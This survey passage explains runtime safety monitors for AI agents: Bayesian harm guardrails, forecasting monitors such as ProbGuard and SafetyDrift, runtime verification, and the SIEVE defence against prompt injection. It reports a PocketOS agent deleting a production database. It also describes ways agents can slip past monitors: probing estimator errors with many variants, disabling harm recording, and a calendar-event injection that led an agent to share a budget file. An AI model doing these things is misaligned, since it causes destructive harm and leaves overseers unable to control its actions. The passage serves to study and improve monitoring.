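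The condition is strict when there are many theories. If a million theories start with equal weights and the designer accepts a 5% chance of failure, α must be below 0.00000005. With α that low, many theories can remain credible, and any one of them can block an action.

### The exploding bandit

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions whose rewards it has to learn. Bengio and colleagues built a version with 10 actions that can explode. At the start of each episode, the simulation gives every action a random list of ten features, each 0 or 1, which the agent can see. It also draws one hidden list of the same form. An action's average reward is the number of positions where both its list and the hidden list have a 1, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The monitor has one theory for each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists.

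The agent chooses at random but favours actions with higher expected rewards, so one extra point of expected reward makes an action about 1.65 times as likely. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode ends after 25 steps. The researchers set the limit at the best action's typical average reward. An action whose average equals the limit sets off an explosion half the time, one whose average is a point lower does so about 16% of the time, and one whose average is two points lower about 2%. This design is meant to imitate cases where what the user wants to maximise, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

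A guardrail checks all ten actions before the agent chooses one, and the agent cannot choose any that the guardrail rejects. If it rejects all ten, the episode ends. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail at several risk thresholds. One guardrail is given the true theory to show how well a monitor could do with perfect knowledge of the risks.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
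| Uses the true theory | Near zero at low thresholds, frequent at 0.1 | Generally higher than with averaging |
| Averages the theories | Zero at low thresholds, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | Low, even at higher thresholds | Low |
| Proposition 4.5, middling α | Similar to averaging | Similar to averaging |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, then lower because of early deaths |
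| Proposition 3.3 | Low | Low |

With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so deaths were few partly because the agent could do so little. The guardrail based on Proposition 3.3 was similarly strict, although the bandit does not meet the proposition's assumptions.

In this test, the guarantee covers only the strictest settings, which reject nearly everything. Each of the 1,024 theories starts with a weight of about 0.00098, so α has to be below that for any guarantee to apply, and below about 0.00005 for one that holds 95% of the time. Intermediate values of α have no guarantee and did no better overall than averaging.

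The bandit was also easier than most real tasks in that harm depends directly on reward. Each reward therefore gives the monitor information about the risk of every action that shares a feature with the chosen one. A coding agent, by contrast, can complete thousands of tasks without learning anything about what happens when it deletes a production volume.

### Small risks allowed at every step

The guardrail that used the true theory had no uncertainty about the risks, but its agent still often died at a threshold of 0.1. The threshold limits the risk of a single action, and the agent takes up to 25 actions per episode. If all 25 carry a risk of 0.1, the chance of surviving the episode is 0.9^25, or about 7%. Keeping the risk of death over the whole episode to 10% would require a threshold of about 0.0042 per action.

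The agents in the experiment did not always take actions at the limit, so 93% is a worst case for a threshold of 0.1. But seeking reward pushes them towards that limit, because actions with a higher average reward in the bandit are also more likely to explode. Once the guardrail has removed the actions above the threshold, the agent prefers the most dangerous of those that remain.

Probabilistic shields have this same problem with risk that builds up over several steps, and neither better knowledge of the environment nor Proposition 4.5 solves it. The proposition's bound holds at all steps at once, but it only ensures that the guardrail does not underestimate the risk of each action. It does not limit the total risk of the actions the guardrail admits.

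### Underestimating the most dangerous actions

Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the estimate from Proposition 4.5 was at least as high as the true risk. They used an agent that chose among all the actions at random, with both the guardrail and the explosions switched off. At larger values of α, the estimate was high enough much more often than the proposition guarantees.

With a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true risk was 0.5. The good overall result came from less dangerous actions, whose risk it tended to overestimate.

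The bandit's design suggests a reason. With α close to 1, the guardrail keeps little more than the theory with the highest weight, which early in an episode is largely a guess. An action is dangerous if its features match the hidden list unusually well, and a guessed list will usually match them less well. If the guess misses two of the matches, the guardrail estimates a true risk of 50% as about 2% and, with a threshold of 0.1, allows the action. For an action with few matches, the guardrail tends to overestimate a risk that is close to zero.

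The overall figure makes the guardrail look safer than it would be in use. The figure weights every action equally, but an agent that seeks reward chooses the dangerous actions more often. Designers testing such a monitor should measure its errors on the actions the agent prefers.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as the first open problem. Some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from a harmless action. If the guardrail rejects that action, the agent never tries it, so the guardrail may never get evidence that it is harmless. The researchers suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would provide this evidence without risky experiments.

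A mentor can also serve as the fallback. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that receives true rewards between 0 and 1 but also considers a very large loss possible. A long run of high rewards makes it wary of novel schemes that could plausibly lead to that loss. If the value it predicts for its future falls below a fixed threshold, a safe mentor takes control.

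Computing the weights is also difficult. A program can update 1,024 theories exactly, but not every theory about a company's servers or a city's traffic, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the weights quickly. The guardrail also needs to find the credible theory that predicts the most harm each time the agent proposes an action, and the researchers consider the credible set much harder to approximate than the weights alone. A co-author introduced the work in a forum post, also called *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, and agrees that obtaining the weights and harm estimates is the hard part. The co-author describes the aim as a safety case that involves proofs, which is less than a formal proof of safety.

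In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio is more hopeful about this problem, because more computing power can bring the estimated weights closer to the exact ones. A more powerful system could therefore have tighter safety bounds. But even exact weights are only as good as the evidence and the list of theories, and more computing power cannot supply missing observations.

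The most basic objection is that both propositions require the list of theories to include the true one, with a weight above zero. The forum essay *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that for a system used in open-ended settings, checking this requirement means checking that the system's picture of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. The essay adds that if the true theory is not on the list, the bound gives no guarantee.

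The paper's appendix gives an example in which none of the monitor's theories is true. A coin is fair, but the monitor considers only two theories, one that favours heads and one that favours tails to the same degree. As the tosses continue, the monitor becomes nearly certain of one theory, then of the other, and keeps switching forever. When observations are independent, the weight does concentrate on whichever theories are closest to the truth overall. That offers little reassurance about safety, because a theory can predict ordinary events very well and still be wrong about a rare disaster. A long list of theories is less likely than a shield's single model to leave out something relevant, but it still can.

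An agent may also exploit errors in the risk estimate. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the estimator. If the estimator wrongly clears 1% of harmful actions and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes 100 variants of a harmful but rewarding action has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The proofs don't cover this problem because they assume exact weights, with no estimation errors.

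The monitor learns about harm from records, which creates a related loophole. As long as the recording works, a theory that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when the system records harm make identical predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. If an agent disables the recording, the data favour the theory about records, under which unrecorded harm does not count. With a small enough α, both theories very probably stay credible until the recording first fails. If tampering also counts as harm under the theory about actual harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper.

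### Risk relative to giving no answer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), from the same research programme, develops the idea of a guardrail based on a posterior, with proofs and arguments but no experiments. Its Predictor is an AI model that estimates the probability that statements in ordinary language are true. The training data distinguish facts from people's claims, so a text in which a person expresses a goal counts as evidence about that person. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that a model trained this way has no reason to skew its risk estimates to bring about some outcome.

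The guardrail asks the Predictor for two probabilities of harm, one if the system releases an answer and one if it abstains. It then compares their log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which doubling a small probability counts for about the same wherever it starts. The system withholds the answer if

log-odds of harm with the answer − log-odds of harm without it ≥ θ.

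This threshold is α in the paper, but the formula here uses θ to avoid confusion with the unrelated α that defines the credible set. The same rule can cover an agent's actions if the designer provides a conservative alternative to compare them with.

If θ is 0.5, the system withholds an answer that raises the risk from 1% to 2%, because the log-odds increase by about 0.70. It releases an answer that raises the risk from 50% to 60%, because the log-odds increase by only 0.41, although the increase in percentage points is ten times as large. An absolute threshold of 0.1 would release the first answer and withhold the second. Like the relative limit on a shield, the log-odds rule keeps the system usable when the background risk is high, but it can then allow large increases.

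The rule also assumes that abstaining is safe. This is often reasonable for a system that answers questions, but the paper acknowledges that cases where abstaining is risky, such as the moving car in the previous section, need a separate analysis.

### A limit for the whole deployment

The guardrail in the exploding bandit had a threshold for each action but none for the episode. The 2026 paper introduces a limit for the whole deployment, called A_safe. A_safe is the largest acceptable rise in the log-odds of harm when the system runs with its guardrail, compared with a system that always abstains.

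A limit on each answer does not by itself ensure that the deployment stays within A_safe. Suppose the risk without any answers is 1%, and each of 25 answers raises the log-odds by 0.1. If these increases add up, the total increase is 2.5 and the risk reaches about 11%, even though a guardrail with θ = 0.5 would have released every answer. To keep the total increase to 0.5, which corresponds to a risk of about 1.6%, each answer could add no more than 0.02.

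Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing the limit among the answers in this way or keeping a running budget that the system draws down as it releases answers that carry some risk. Either method requires the designer to show how the separate rises combine, since they may not simply add up. The paper leaves this for later and meanwhile treats compliance with A_safe as a condition that the designer must check or assume.

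Its main theorem concerns a different danger, that training produces a Predictor whose errors lead the guardrail to admit too much harm. A Predictor is dangerous if its deployment would exceed A_safe even with the guardrail in place. The theorem groups possible Predictors by their score on the training objective. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, multiplied by the greatest factor by which training can increase the share within a group. If at most one in a million Predictors in each group is dangerous before training, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the probability is at most 0.1%.

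Nobody can calculate either number directly for a real system. The paper argues that the shares are small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Its example is a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users, each over 100 critical turns of conversation. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 errors is 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues present this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence.

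The assumption matters a great deal, though, because a Predictor that fails to recognise one kind of manipulation may fail on every turn where that manipulation occurs. If one Predictor in 100 had such a blind spot, the share of Predictors that make all the errors would be close to 1%. Adversarial search could show that dangerous Predictors are common in some group, but according to the paper, a search that finds none cannot prove that they are rare.

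The theorem also defines safety relative to the posterior, not the truth. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, even a perfect Predictor may underestimate it, and the paper excludes harm from such mistakes. It also leaves adversarial queries and the safety of agents built on the Predictor to other work. So although the training method is meant to prevent the monitor from developing its own goals, an agent that searches for high-reward actions could still find ones the monitor misjudges.

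## Forecasting a violation several steps ahead

Shields and Bayesian guardrails both need a model of what an action can lead to. Another kind of monitor instead learns from logs how often an agent in a given situation went on to break a constraint. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) defines a predictive monitor as a program that uses the run so far to compute the probability that a given pattern, such as a violation, will appear now or within the next k steps. Forecasts are most useful when each step looks harmless on its own. For example, an agent may read customer records, save them to a file and email the file outside the company. A monitor that judges one step at a time is unlikely to raise an alarm before the email.

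*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) is an early monitor of this kind for agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. These agents compute a Q-value for each available action, which is the total reward they expect if they take that action. SMARLA groups situations whose Q-values round to the same figures and records which groups a run has visited. A classifier trained on earlier runs uses this record to estimate the probability of a violation, with a confidence interval. The alarm goes off when the upper end of the interval reaches 50%.

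The researchers tested SMARLA on 1,000 runs of each of three simulated tasks. It predicted all 99 violations when the agent balanced a pole on a cart, with 11 false alarms, and all 132 when it drove a car out of a valley, with 2. On a simulated highway it predicted 40 of 59 collisions and raised 46 false alarms, so fewer than half of its alarms were correct. Warnings also came later on the highway, about 3 steps before the collision on average, compared with 104 steps for the cart and 74 for the valley. Lowering the alarm threshold to 25% brought earlier warnings and more false alarms, and raising it to 75% did the opposite.

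### Learning a chain from logs

SMARLA needs the agent's Q-values, which a language-model agent does not compute. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that needs only a record of the situations the agent passes through. An expert first chooses a few predicates, which are true-or-false statements. For a household robot that must not leave a lit stove unattended for too long, the predicates are "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "the robot has been away longer than the limit". Each combination of true and false values is a state, so three predicates give at most eight states, and the designer removes any that are impossible.

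ProbGuard then counts how often each state followed each other state in the logs. In the paper's example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next 31 times, which gives a probability of about 17%. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A transition that never occurred in the logs may still be possible, so ProbGuard adds one to the count of every transition the designer allows. If state i occurred nᵢ times, state j followed it nᵢⱼ times, and the designer allows kᵢ transitions from i, the estimate is

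P(j after i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ).

While the agent runs, a model checker uses the chain to compute P_safe, the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from its current one. ProbGuard intervenes when P_safe falls below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes it stricter. With θ = 0.9, a P_safe of 0.86 triggers an intervention. ProbGuard can stop the agent, or add a warning to its prompt that gives the safety rule, the current state and the evidence for the forecast.

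ProbGuard assumes that the agent will behave as it did in the logs, whereas a probabilistic shield assumes the safest possible choices from now on. ProbGuard's forecast therefore includes the risks the agent usually takes later. However, it scores the current state and not the proposed action, so a reckless proposal and a careful one get the same score in the same state.

### A chain with three states

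A small example shows how the threshold determines when the alarm goes off. Suppose an agent is in one of three states: safe, exposed (it has read confidential data) or violated (it has sent the data outside the company). At each step, a safe agent stays safe with probability 0.9 and becomes exposed with probability 0.1. An exposed agent stays exposed with probability 0.7 and commits the violation with probability 0.3.

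The monitor looks three steps ahead. For an exposed agent, P_safe, the probability of avoiding a violation over those three steps, is 0.7³ = 0.343. A safe agent cannot commit a violation in a single step, and its chance of committing one within two steps is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. An exposed agent's chance within two steps is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, so a safe agent's chance within three steps is 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.51 = 0.078, which gives it a P_safe of 0.922.

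In an example run, the agent is in the safe state at steps 1 to 3, the exposed state at steps 4 and 5, and the violated state at step 6. The last column of the table covers all six-step runs that start in the safe state and end without a violation.

| Threshold θ | Alarm in this run | Share of compliant runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Step 6, too late | None |
| 0.5 | Step 4, two steps ahead | 26% |
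| 0.95 | Step 1, five steps ahead | All |

Changing the threshold between 0.35 and 0.92 makes no difference, because P_safe changes only when the agent changes state. A designer who wants finer control has to add states, and then needs more logs to estimate the extra probabilities. Without the three-step limit, P_safe would be zero from the start and every threshold would trigger an alarm at step 1, because this chain has no state for a finished task.

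### The accuracy guarantee

Wang and colleagues prove that, with enough logs, the estimate of P_safe is very probably close to the true value:

Pr(|estimated P_safe − true P_safe| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

They use ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. An estimate of 0.86 then means that the true value lies between 0.76 and 0.96, with 95% confidence that the logs were representative. When an estimate is within 0.1 of θ, the true value could be on either side of θ.

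The proof uses a number B that limits how much errors in the transition probabilities can grow when the model checker combines them. With enough visits to each state, all the estimated transition probabilities are within ε/B of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ. The error in P_safe is then at most B times ε/B, which is ε. The number of visits required grows with the square of B.

For the household tasks, B ranged from 1 to 481, and the guarantee would require between 530 and about 100,000 logged runs. For driving, B was between 10 million and 100 million, because the car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore used the plain counts for driving, without adding one to each. This lowers the requirement to between 185 and 1,016 runs, but the guarantee then covers only the property being monitored and holds only if transitions missing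 from the logs never happen.

The experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, too few for the guarantee to cover any of the results. Wang and colleagues say they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful with realistic amounts of data. The guarantee also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one and that the logs come from the same behaviour the monitor will be used on.

### Warning time against false alarms in driving

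The driving tests used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. ProbGuard warned of the violation in all seven scenarios, and the table gives the average warning time in seconds. The last row comes from separate runs in which the car broke no rule.

| Rule broken | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
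| Red light, first scenario | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Red light, second scenario | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Red light, third scenario | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| No collisions, first scenario | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| No collisions, second scenario | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Yielding in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

Only θ = 0.3 is usable, and at that setting the warning is shorter than a second in three of the seven scenarios. A car at 50 km/h covers about five metres in 0.34 seconds, so some of these detections would come too late and count as misses. The warnings are longest at θ = 0.7, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run at that setting, so their length doesn't show that it can forecast violations.

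Wang and colleagues compare ProbGuard with REDriver, an older monitor that measures how close the car is to breaking a rule. REDriver at its most cautious setting warned earlier than ProbGuard at θ = 0.3 in three scenarios, later in two and at the same time in two. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for REDriver, so it is unclear which monitor better balances early warning against false alarms.

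A designer can also forecast further ahead to get earlier warnings. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, tested this with monitors that predict whether a software agent will fail its task, rather than whether it will break a safety rule. They set each threshold to allow false alarms on about 10% of successful runs. Monitors with longer horizons consistently warned earlier, but on two of the four benchmarks some of them caught fewer failures. The researchers explain that a longer horizon labels more early steps as risky, including steps far from the failure, which makes the threshold harder to set.

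### Stopping or warning a household agent

In the household tests, a simulated robot ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. ProbGuard either stopped the robot or added a warning to its prompt. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, compares the drop in completed tasks with the drop in violations.

| Response | θ | Violation rate | Tasks completed | Completions lost per violation prevented |
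|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% | – |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 0.91 |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 0.95 |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 1.10 |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 1.29 |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 0.44 |

The paper gives no false-alarm rate for these tests, but the last column roughly shows how well the forecasts separate safe runs from unsafe ones. Stopping runs at random before they begin would reduce completions and violations in the same proportion, losing 1.46 completions per violation prevented. Stopping at θ = 0.9 loses 1.29, only slightly better. Most of that setting's 94% reduction in violations therefore comes from stopping nearly every run.

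Warnings did much better, reducing violations by 65% while keeping 80% of the completions. The robot can carry on after a false alarm, so a false alarm does little harm. Dantas and colleagues cite the 65% figure in their survey, but they give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

Violations can also fall when the forecasts are wrong. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, used a language model's forecasts to decide which of an agent's actions to allow. When they inverted the forecasts, the agent's safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1 out of 100, while its task-completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7.

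### A separate chain for each kind of task

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) applies the method to agents that handle files, run code and send messages. Each state records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. The first two can never fall. Twelve rules convert the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. For example, reading credentials makes the state at least elevated, and irreversibly sending sensitive data over the network makes it violated.

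The researchers logged 357 runs of 40 tasks by an agent based on Claude Sonnet. A single chain for all the tasks was misleading. It gave a 46% chance of a violation within five steps from the mild level but only 30% from the critical level, because mild states were especially common in research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation. The researchers therefore built a chain for each of four task categories and gave each category its own threshold.

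In research and communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, and one at the elevated level had a 97% chance. In data handling, the chance was between 56% and 67% from every level short of a violation. In system administration and code debugging, it was below 5%.

On 72 test runs, 38 of them with violations, the monitor caught 94.7% of the violations with a false-alarm rate of 11.8%. It raised the alarm an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% with a false-alarm rate of 38.2%. Showing it the three most recent actions raised these figures to 57.9% and 47.1%. Of the alarm thresholds tested, about 0.4 to 0.5 worked best, with detection above 90% and false alarms below 15%.

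The task category alone could account for these results. Across all 357 runs, flagging every data-handling and communication task at its first step, and no others, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 compliant runs (12%). Dhodapkar and Pishori did not compare their monitor with this rule, and the language-model judges did not have the category-specific statistics. The tests therefore give little evidence that following the agent's steps helps predict violations beyond knowing the task category.

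Dhodapkar and Pishori report that each check takes less than 0.001 milliseconds, because the monitor looks up probabilities computed in advance. But their fixed rules can classify only 85% of steps, and a language model has to classify the rest. If each language model call takes 588 milliseconds, as the step-by-step judge did, the average is about 88 milliseconds per step.

### Decisive facts missing from the states

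A forecast can be wrong because two different situations share a state. In the three-state example, half of the exposed agents might have removed all personal details from their summaries and had no risk of a leak, while the other half kept the raw data and had a 60% risk at each step. The average risk is still 30%, so the monitor gives both groups a P_safe of 0.343. The true values are 1 for the first group and 0.064 for the second. More logs make the average more precise but do not separate the groups.

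SafetyDrift registers that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but it does not check whether the agent removed the sensitive parts first. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that some of the runs they labelled as violations may have been harmless. The detection rate cannot reveal these errors because the same rules supply both the labels and the monitor's states. The researchers suggest a classifier that reads the content of each action, though it would cost much more to run. They also tested a version of SafetyDrift that takes the previous state into account, but its detection and false-alarm rates were the same as the original's.

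Wang and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a coarse set of predicates can bias the forecasts and that their accuracy guarantee does not cover this error. They propose automated methods for finding better predicates. Adding detail does not always help, since SMARLA's accuracy fell in tests both when its groups were too broad and when they were too narrow to learn from.

Monitors that read the full record don't rely on fixed states, but they also have trouble forecasting. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), people and models read records cut off before any openly unethical step and predict whether each will end in one. The benchmark scores their predictions with F1, which combines precision and the detection rate. People scored 0.91 after the researchers excluded the weakest annotators. Safety classifiers from the Qwen3Guard family scored between 0.18 and 0.26, below the 0.67 that always predicting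 an unethical ending would score. The general-purpose model Gemma3-27B scored 0.84. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of seven models, several detected far fewer risky steps when they had to look beyond the next action.

### Logs with few violations

A chain can learn what leads to a violation only if the logs contain violations. SafetyDrift's logs included 80 in data handling but only 4 in system administration and 2 in code debugging. The forecast was below 5% in every state of those last two categories, so a threshold of 0.4 would never trigger an alarm in them. The PocketOS agent was doing this kind of technical work when it deleted the database. A much lower threshold could trigger an alarm, but it would depend on probabilities estimated from a handful of cases.

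Dhodapkar and Pishori found that after about 200 runs, their chain predicted the next risk level nearly as well as it did with more data. This performance depends mostly on common transitions, so it is weak evidence of how well the chain predicts rare ones. Violations were also unusually common in their tests. If one run in 200 contained a violation and the error rates stayed the same, only about 4% of the alarms would be correct.

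ProbGuard handles missing transitions by adding one to each count, but the resulting probability depends heavily on the amount of data. If a state appears 30 times, has three allowed successors and never leads to a violation, the estimated risk is 1/33, or 3%. After 3,000 appearances, it is 0.03%. A 3% risk at each step compounds to 46% over 20 steps, enough to cause false alarms in a state that has never led to harm. The plain counts used for driving err in the other direction by assigning zero probability to any transition missing from the logs.

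### Agents that change

An update to the agent's model, tools or instructions can make the learned probabilities outdated. ProbGuard does not update its chain while the agent runs, and Wang and colleagues leave such updates to future work. SMARLA depends even more closely on one version of the agent, because further training can change the Q-values that define its groups. When a run reaches a group absent from the training data, SMARLA ignores that group and relies on the others. Zolfagharian and colleagues say such groups were rare in their tests and suggest stopping the agent as a more cautious option.

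Dhodapkar and Pishori argue that the risk may depend more on the task and the tools than on the model. They ran 19 tasks with Claude Haiku and found an 11.6% chance of moving from the mild state to the violated state in one step, compared with 11.9% for Claude Sonnet on the same scenarios. They describe this result as preliminary, and both models come from the same developer. An agent trained to seek higher rewards could find a route that neither model took, and the monitor would estimate that route's risk from the record of the most similar known state.

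ProbGuard learns from runs without interventions, but an agent that receives its warnings may act differently, as intended. The chain does not include this effect, so P_safe estimates what would happen if nobody intervened. It does not measure whether an early alarm improves the outcome, which researchers have tested more directly with robots.

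## Monitors that can answer "cannot tell"

The forecasting monitors give every situation a probability, even when their states lack the decisive fact. A monitor can also return an undetermined verdict and leave the next step to the trigger. The best next step depends on why the verdict is undetermined. The log so far may break no rule, but later actions could. A fact may be missing, as when a monitor has a volume's identifier but no record of whether the volume holds production data. The rule may be ambiguous, as when a ban on sharing confidential files does not specify whether the agent may share a summary of one. Or the monitor may have failed, for example because a language model it relies on did not answer in time.

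### Rules that no finite log can settle

In Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's three-valued runtime verification, the verdict on a rule in temporal logic is "true" if every possible continuation of the log would satisfy the rule, "false" if every continuation would violate it, and undetermined otherwise.

Suppose an agent publishes a report and also answers customers' requests. The table applies two rules to one log.

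| Step | Event | "Never publish before approval" | "Every request is eventually answered" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer sends request A | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| 2 | An editor approves the report | True | Undetermined |
| 3 | The agent publishes the report | True | Undetermined |
| 4 | The agent answers request A | True | Undetermined |

The approval at step 2 permanently satisfies the first rule, because any later publication will come after approval. If the agent had published at step 2 instead, the verdict would have been permanently "false".

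The second rule stays undetermined however long the log becomes. After any finite log, the agent could answer every open request and receive no more, which would satisfy the rule, or a new request could arrive and never get an answer, which would break it.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart also proposed a four-valued version that splits the undetermined verdict into "presumably true" and "presumably false", depending on whether the rule would hold if the log ended now. The second rule is presumably false after step 1, when request A is open, and presumably true after step 4.

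A deadline makes violations detectable. If the rule requires an answer within 24 hours, the verdict becomes "false" once a request has been open for longer, but it never becomes "true" while new requests can arrive. Similarly, an agent can break the rule "never delete production data" at any moment, so the verdict can become "false" but never "true". Under such rules, the verdict for a compliant agent is normally undetermined, and a trigger that fired on undetermined verdicts would fire at every step. The trigger only needs to check whether the proposed action would turn the verdict to "false".

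### Constraints that a gate can enforce

Ray proves exactly which constraints a monitor can enforce in this way. The proof concerns a gate, which must allow or block each action before it takes effect and cannot undo it afterwards. The gate must never let a violation through, and it must never block or alter an action in a run that would have complied.

A gate can meet both requirements only if the constraint has two properties. Every violation must become certain at some step, so that nothing later in the log can undo it. The gate's memory must also be enough to determine whether a log is still free of violations. In Ray's model, this memory consists of a fixed number of internal states, some stored values, and counters for items such as recipients. That is enough to enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient. The gate adds the proposed amount to the recipient's total for the day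 and blocks the transfer if the sum exceeds the cap.

The rule "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm" lacks the first property. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate cannot recover the money. If it blocks the payment, it may stop a run in which the confirmation would have followed. A more powerful kind of monitor could enforce the rule by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives, but this fails if the confirmation is a receipt that the payee sends only after getting the money. A designer can often replace the rule with one that a gate can enforce, such as "never pay without prior confirmation". Ray shows that letting the gate substitute a different action does not enable it to enforce more constraints.

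The theorem assumes that the gate receives correct answers to questions of fact, such as whether an email contains personal information. It therefore covers uncertainty about future events, but not missing facts or judges that can make mistakes.

Ray also proves a limit on checking the rules. If a rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no program can determine for every set of rules whether it could ever fire. A designer could then deploy a rule that can never raise an alarm and have no general method of finding out. The problem is solvable for a more restricted language, whose counters only go up and whose rules compare each counter with fixed limits. That language can still express spending caps, quotas and bans on sending messages after the user has revoked access.

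### A second check for unresolved actions

*SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that handles missing facts by passing unclear actions to a second stage. The monitor protects agents against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, document or other material that the agent reads.

Before the agent starts, a language model turns the user's request into an Intent Graph, which lists the expected tool calls, their order, and where each argument's value should come from. A value may come from the user (such as a payment of $50), a named field in an earlier result (a temperature), or the free text of an earlier result (an account number in an email).

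A program then compares each proposed action with the graph and returns one of three outcomes:

- Pass: the action matches exactly one expected call, and every argument has the expected value.
- Deviation: the action matches no expected call, or an argument conflicts with its expected value.
- Unresolved: the action matches several expected calls, or the program cannot work out what value an argument should have.

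SIEVE lets an action that passes go ahead and sends the other two outcomes to the second stage. Even definite mismatches go there, because the graph is only a language model's forecast of how the task will go, and a legitimate task can take an unexpected turn once the agent has read the relevant documents.

The second stage computes a score from four numbers between 0 and 1:

score = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × source + 0.1 × (1 − risk).

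Relevance measures how similar the agent's justification is to the user's request. Necessity is a language model's estimate of how much the task requires the action. The source value reflects how reliable the information behind the action is, and each tool has a fixed risk value. SIEVE approves the action if the score is at least 0.8, blocks it if the score is 0.5 or less, and otherwise asks the user.

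Suppose relevance is 0.8 and the source value is 0.5. Reading a file has a risk of 0.1, so SIEVE approves it when necessity is at least 0.83. Transferring money has a risk of 1, so necessity must be at least 0.96. This minimum is the same for a $5 transfer and a $50,000 one, whereas a cost-based threshold would become stricter as the possible loss grew. Liang and colleagues do not treat the score as a calibrated probability, so it cannot simply replace p in a cost formula.

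They tested SIEVE on two collections of simulated tasks. In AgentDojo, where the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, the user usually names the operation to perform. In AgentLure, where they ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the agent has to infer the operation from what it reads. The table also shows the defence that stopped the most attacks in each collection.

| Defence | AgentLure: attacks that succeeded | AgentLure: tasks completed without attacks | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attacks |
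|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 100% | 12.0% | 89.7% |
| SIEVE | 5.9% | 97.5% | 0.3% | 87.6% |
| IPIGuard | 2.8% | 42.5% | – | – |
| MELON | – | – | 0.2% | 72.2% |

IPIGuard holds the agent to a plan made in advance, which helps explain both why it stopped more attacks and why more than half of the ordinary tasks failed. MELON runs the agent again with the user's request hidden and compares the tool calls from the two runs.

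On AgentLure tasks without attacks, SIEVE used the second stage 2.05 times per task, compared with 3.60 times for a version that sent every monitored action there. The first stage therefore saved some work, but more than half of the checks still needed a language model. Both versions completed 97.5% of the tasks.

When SIEVE asked the user a question, another language model answered in the user's place, and it saw only the original request. The results are therefore little evidence of how well people would settle the unclear cases.

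### Missing evidence that the monitor does not notice

Nineteen of the 320 AgentLure attacks succeeded against SIEVE, and Liang and colleagues traced all of them to missing evidence. In each case, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in an email, event or other external source, and the attacker had replaced the genuine instructions completely.

In one test, the user asked the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar event called "Introductory Meeting". The attacker had changed the event's description to an instruction to share a budget file with an outsider. The second stage approved the action. Without an authenticated copy of the original description, nothing in the log distinguished the false instruction from a real one, and Liang and colleagues note that even the user might not know whether it was genuine.

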